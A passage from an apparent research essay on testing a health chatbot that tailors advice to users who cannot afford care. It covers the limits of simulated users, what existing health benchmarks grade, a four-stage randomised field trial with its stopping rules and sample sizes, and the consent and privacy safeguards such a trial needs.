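Simulated users are probably too cooperative. In *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026) compared them with the users in 1,000 real conversations on many subjects, including health. Real users wrote about 150 words per conversation, while six of the seven kinds of simulated user wrote between 309 and 2,102. Simulated users also generally revealed more about themselves and gave more praise. Where a real patient might write only "cant afford dr", a simulated one might volunteer that she has no insurance, owes money for her last visit and has no car.

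Before any release, the developer could recruit people who have recently put off care because of cost, have them act out cases with the assistant, and then ask them what they would do, where and by when. Their answers would show whether they took a plan to watch for warning signs as permission to stay at home. Because they would be acting, without real pain or a bill, their answers may not match what they would do if they were ill.

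### What health benchmarks grade

Existing benchmarks supply some of the cases and criteria for these tests. HealthBench, which OpenAI published in 2025, contains 5,000 health conversations with grading criteria that physicians wrote. A study by You et al. used 453 of its conversations about emergency referral, choosing those where physicians had agreed on the category. Of these, 139 were emergencies, 134 were not, and 180 depended on something the user had not said. In that last group, a good reply asks for the missing fact or explains what would make the problem an emergency.

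In a study by You and colleagues, five models sorted these conversations into the three categories. The models recognised between 62% and 86% of the cases that depended on a missing fact, and each sent at most 6 of the 134 non-emergencies to emergency care. Sorting a conversation is easier to grade than writing a reply, but these figures do not measure what the models would have told a user.

HealthBench also grades whether replies suit the medical resources and common diseases of the user's region. That is useful for the mother in rural Nigeria, but it doesn't cover whether one person in a rich country can pay. Vatanparvar, Joshi and colleagues (2026) note in *PatientAgentBench* that only 14% of HealthBench's criteria apply to more than one conversation, so a developer who adds cases about money will have to write most of the criteria too.

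*PatientAgentBench*, from Amazon, tests whether an assistant that can book appointments and renew prescriptions also checks whether the patient is in danger. Across ten models, the share of conversations that passed on triage ranged from 32% to 88%. Assistants often handled an administrative request without asking about symptoms. An assistant that helps people find cheap care could easily make the same mistake. For example, a user with chest pain might ask "is there a free clinic near me?" and receive only an address.

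*ClinConsensus* (2026), a benchmark for Chinese medical models, has criteria similar to a warning-sign plan. It checks whether the assistant explains when its advice to stay at home stops applying, and whether it asks about signs such as blue lips or fainting when it cannot tell if something is an emergency. It also checks whether advice respects the user's religious or cultural needs. A developer could add criteria about money, such as whether the assistant names a place that can see the user in time and warns them about the bill. The benchmarks on practical help described earlier could serve as templates for these criteria.

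### A staged field trial

These tests don't measure whether people get care. The review *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes* found that experiments on trust in chatbot advice mostly measured what people intended to do. Alamoudi and colleagues cite a review of 22 studies of AI triage, none of which used data from real patients in routine general practice. They recommend randomised trials or, where randomisation is impossible, comparisons of trends before and after a launch.

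A cautious trial could have four stages:

1. The adapted assistant writes replies to real messages, but only clinicians see them. They compare each one with the reply the user received.
2. A few hundred volunteers use the adapted assistant while a nurse reads every conversation within the hour and calls anyone who may be in danger.
3. A computer randomly assigns consenting users to adapted or unadapted advice. Each person stays in one group throughout, so that nobody sees both kinds.
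4. If the results are good, the developer releases the adapted version gradually and keeps checking for errors, including among groups such as older people and those who write in a second language.

In the randomised stage, staff would call participants after two days to ask whether and where they sought care, or what stopped them. In calls after one and three months, staff would ask about bills, debts and skipped medicines, since a hospital bill can take weeks to arrive. With permission, the researchers would also check records of visits, admissions and deaths. They need both the calls and the records because the Denver callers' accounts often differed from the nurses' notes, and hospital records leave out people who stayed at home.

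A rise in hospital admissions could mean that the adapted advice delayed treatment until people were sicker, or that it persuaded people with real emergencies to seek care. To tell which, clinicians who do not know which advice each person received should review every serious case and judge whether a delay made it worse.

The number of users a trial needs depends on which outcome it measures. Suppose half of the people whom the unadapted assistant sends to emergency care actually go. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 60%, the trial needs about 385 such people in each group. If one user in 20 gets that advice, each group needs 7,700 users. Serious harm is much rarer, and if it affects one user in 1,000, detecting a doubling would take about 23,500 users per group. A trial of ordinary size could show that more people reach care, but it could easily miss a small rise in deaths.

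The trial therefore needs a stopping rule. An independent committee should pause the trial after any death or serious injury that reviewers think the adapted advice may have caused. The committee also needs a rule for when less obvious cases form a pattern. If the groups are the same size and the advice makes no difference, each harmful delay is equally likely to occur in either group. The chance that at least 9 of the first 10 would occur in the adapted group is then about 1%, so the committee could stop the trial if that happens. Checking more often raises the chance of a false alarm, so the plan should set the date or case count for each check in advance. The committee should also stop the trial if the unadapted advice proves clearly more harmful.

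### Consent and privacy

Randomly assigning people to different advice is defensible only while nobody knows which advice is better. Both groups must get the same clear warning in an emergency, and the trial should not withhold help that a participant asks for, such as telling her whether a hospital has to examine her. If trial staff call a participant and find she is at home with signs of appendicitis, they have to urge her to go to a hospital, even though this makes the two groups more alike and harm from the advice harder to detect.

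People with no other source of advice may feel they have to take part in the study. The assistant should therefore answer them in the same way if they refuse, and should not ask for consent during an emergency. The researchers can ask users for consent when they open an account, and pay them for time spent on follow-up calls.

The trial would collect each participant's symptoms, debts and perhaps immigration status, which could seriously harm them if a debt collector, an employer or the immigration authorities obtained the data. HIPAA, the main US law on medical privacy, covers most doctors, hospitals and insurers, but often does not cover a company whose chatbot people use on their own. The researchers should collect an income band instead of an exact income, and leave out immigration status unless they need it. They should store names and phone numbers apart from the conversations and set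 a date for deleting them. They need separate permission to access hospital records, which participants can refuse without leaving the trial. A US federal Certificate of Confidentiality can also protect research records from most court demands.

Callers should not mention a participant's health or debts in a voicemail, because she may share her phone with a relative or an employer.

Strict privacy rules will not persuade everyone to take part. People who owe money often avoid calls from unknown numbers, and undocumented immigrants may refuse any link to hospital records. In the Denver study, researchers reached only a minority of the callers they tried to survey. If the people who drop out are the ones who stayed at home because of the cost, the adapted advice will look safer than it is. Researchers testing adapted advice should offer text messages as well as calls, check death records for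 everyone who agreed to it, and report how the results would change if the missing people had done badly.
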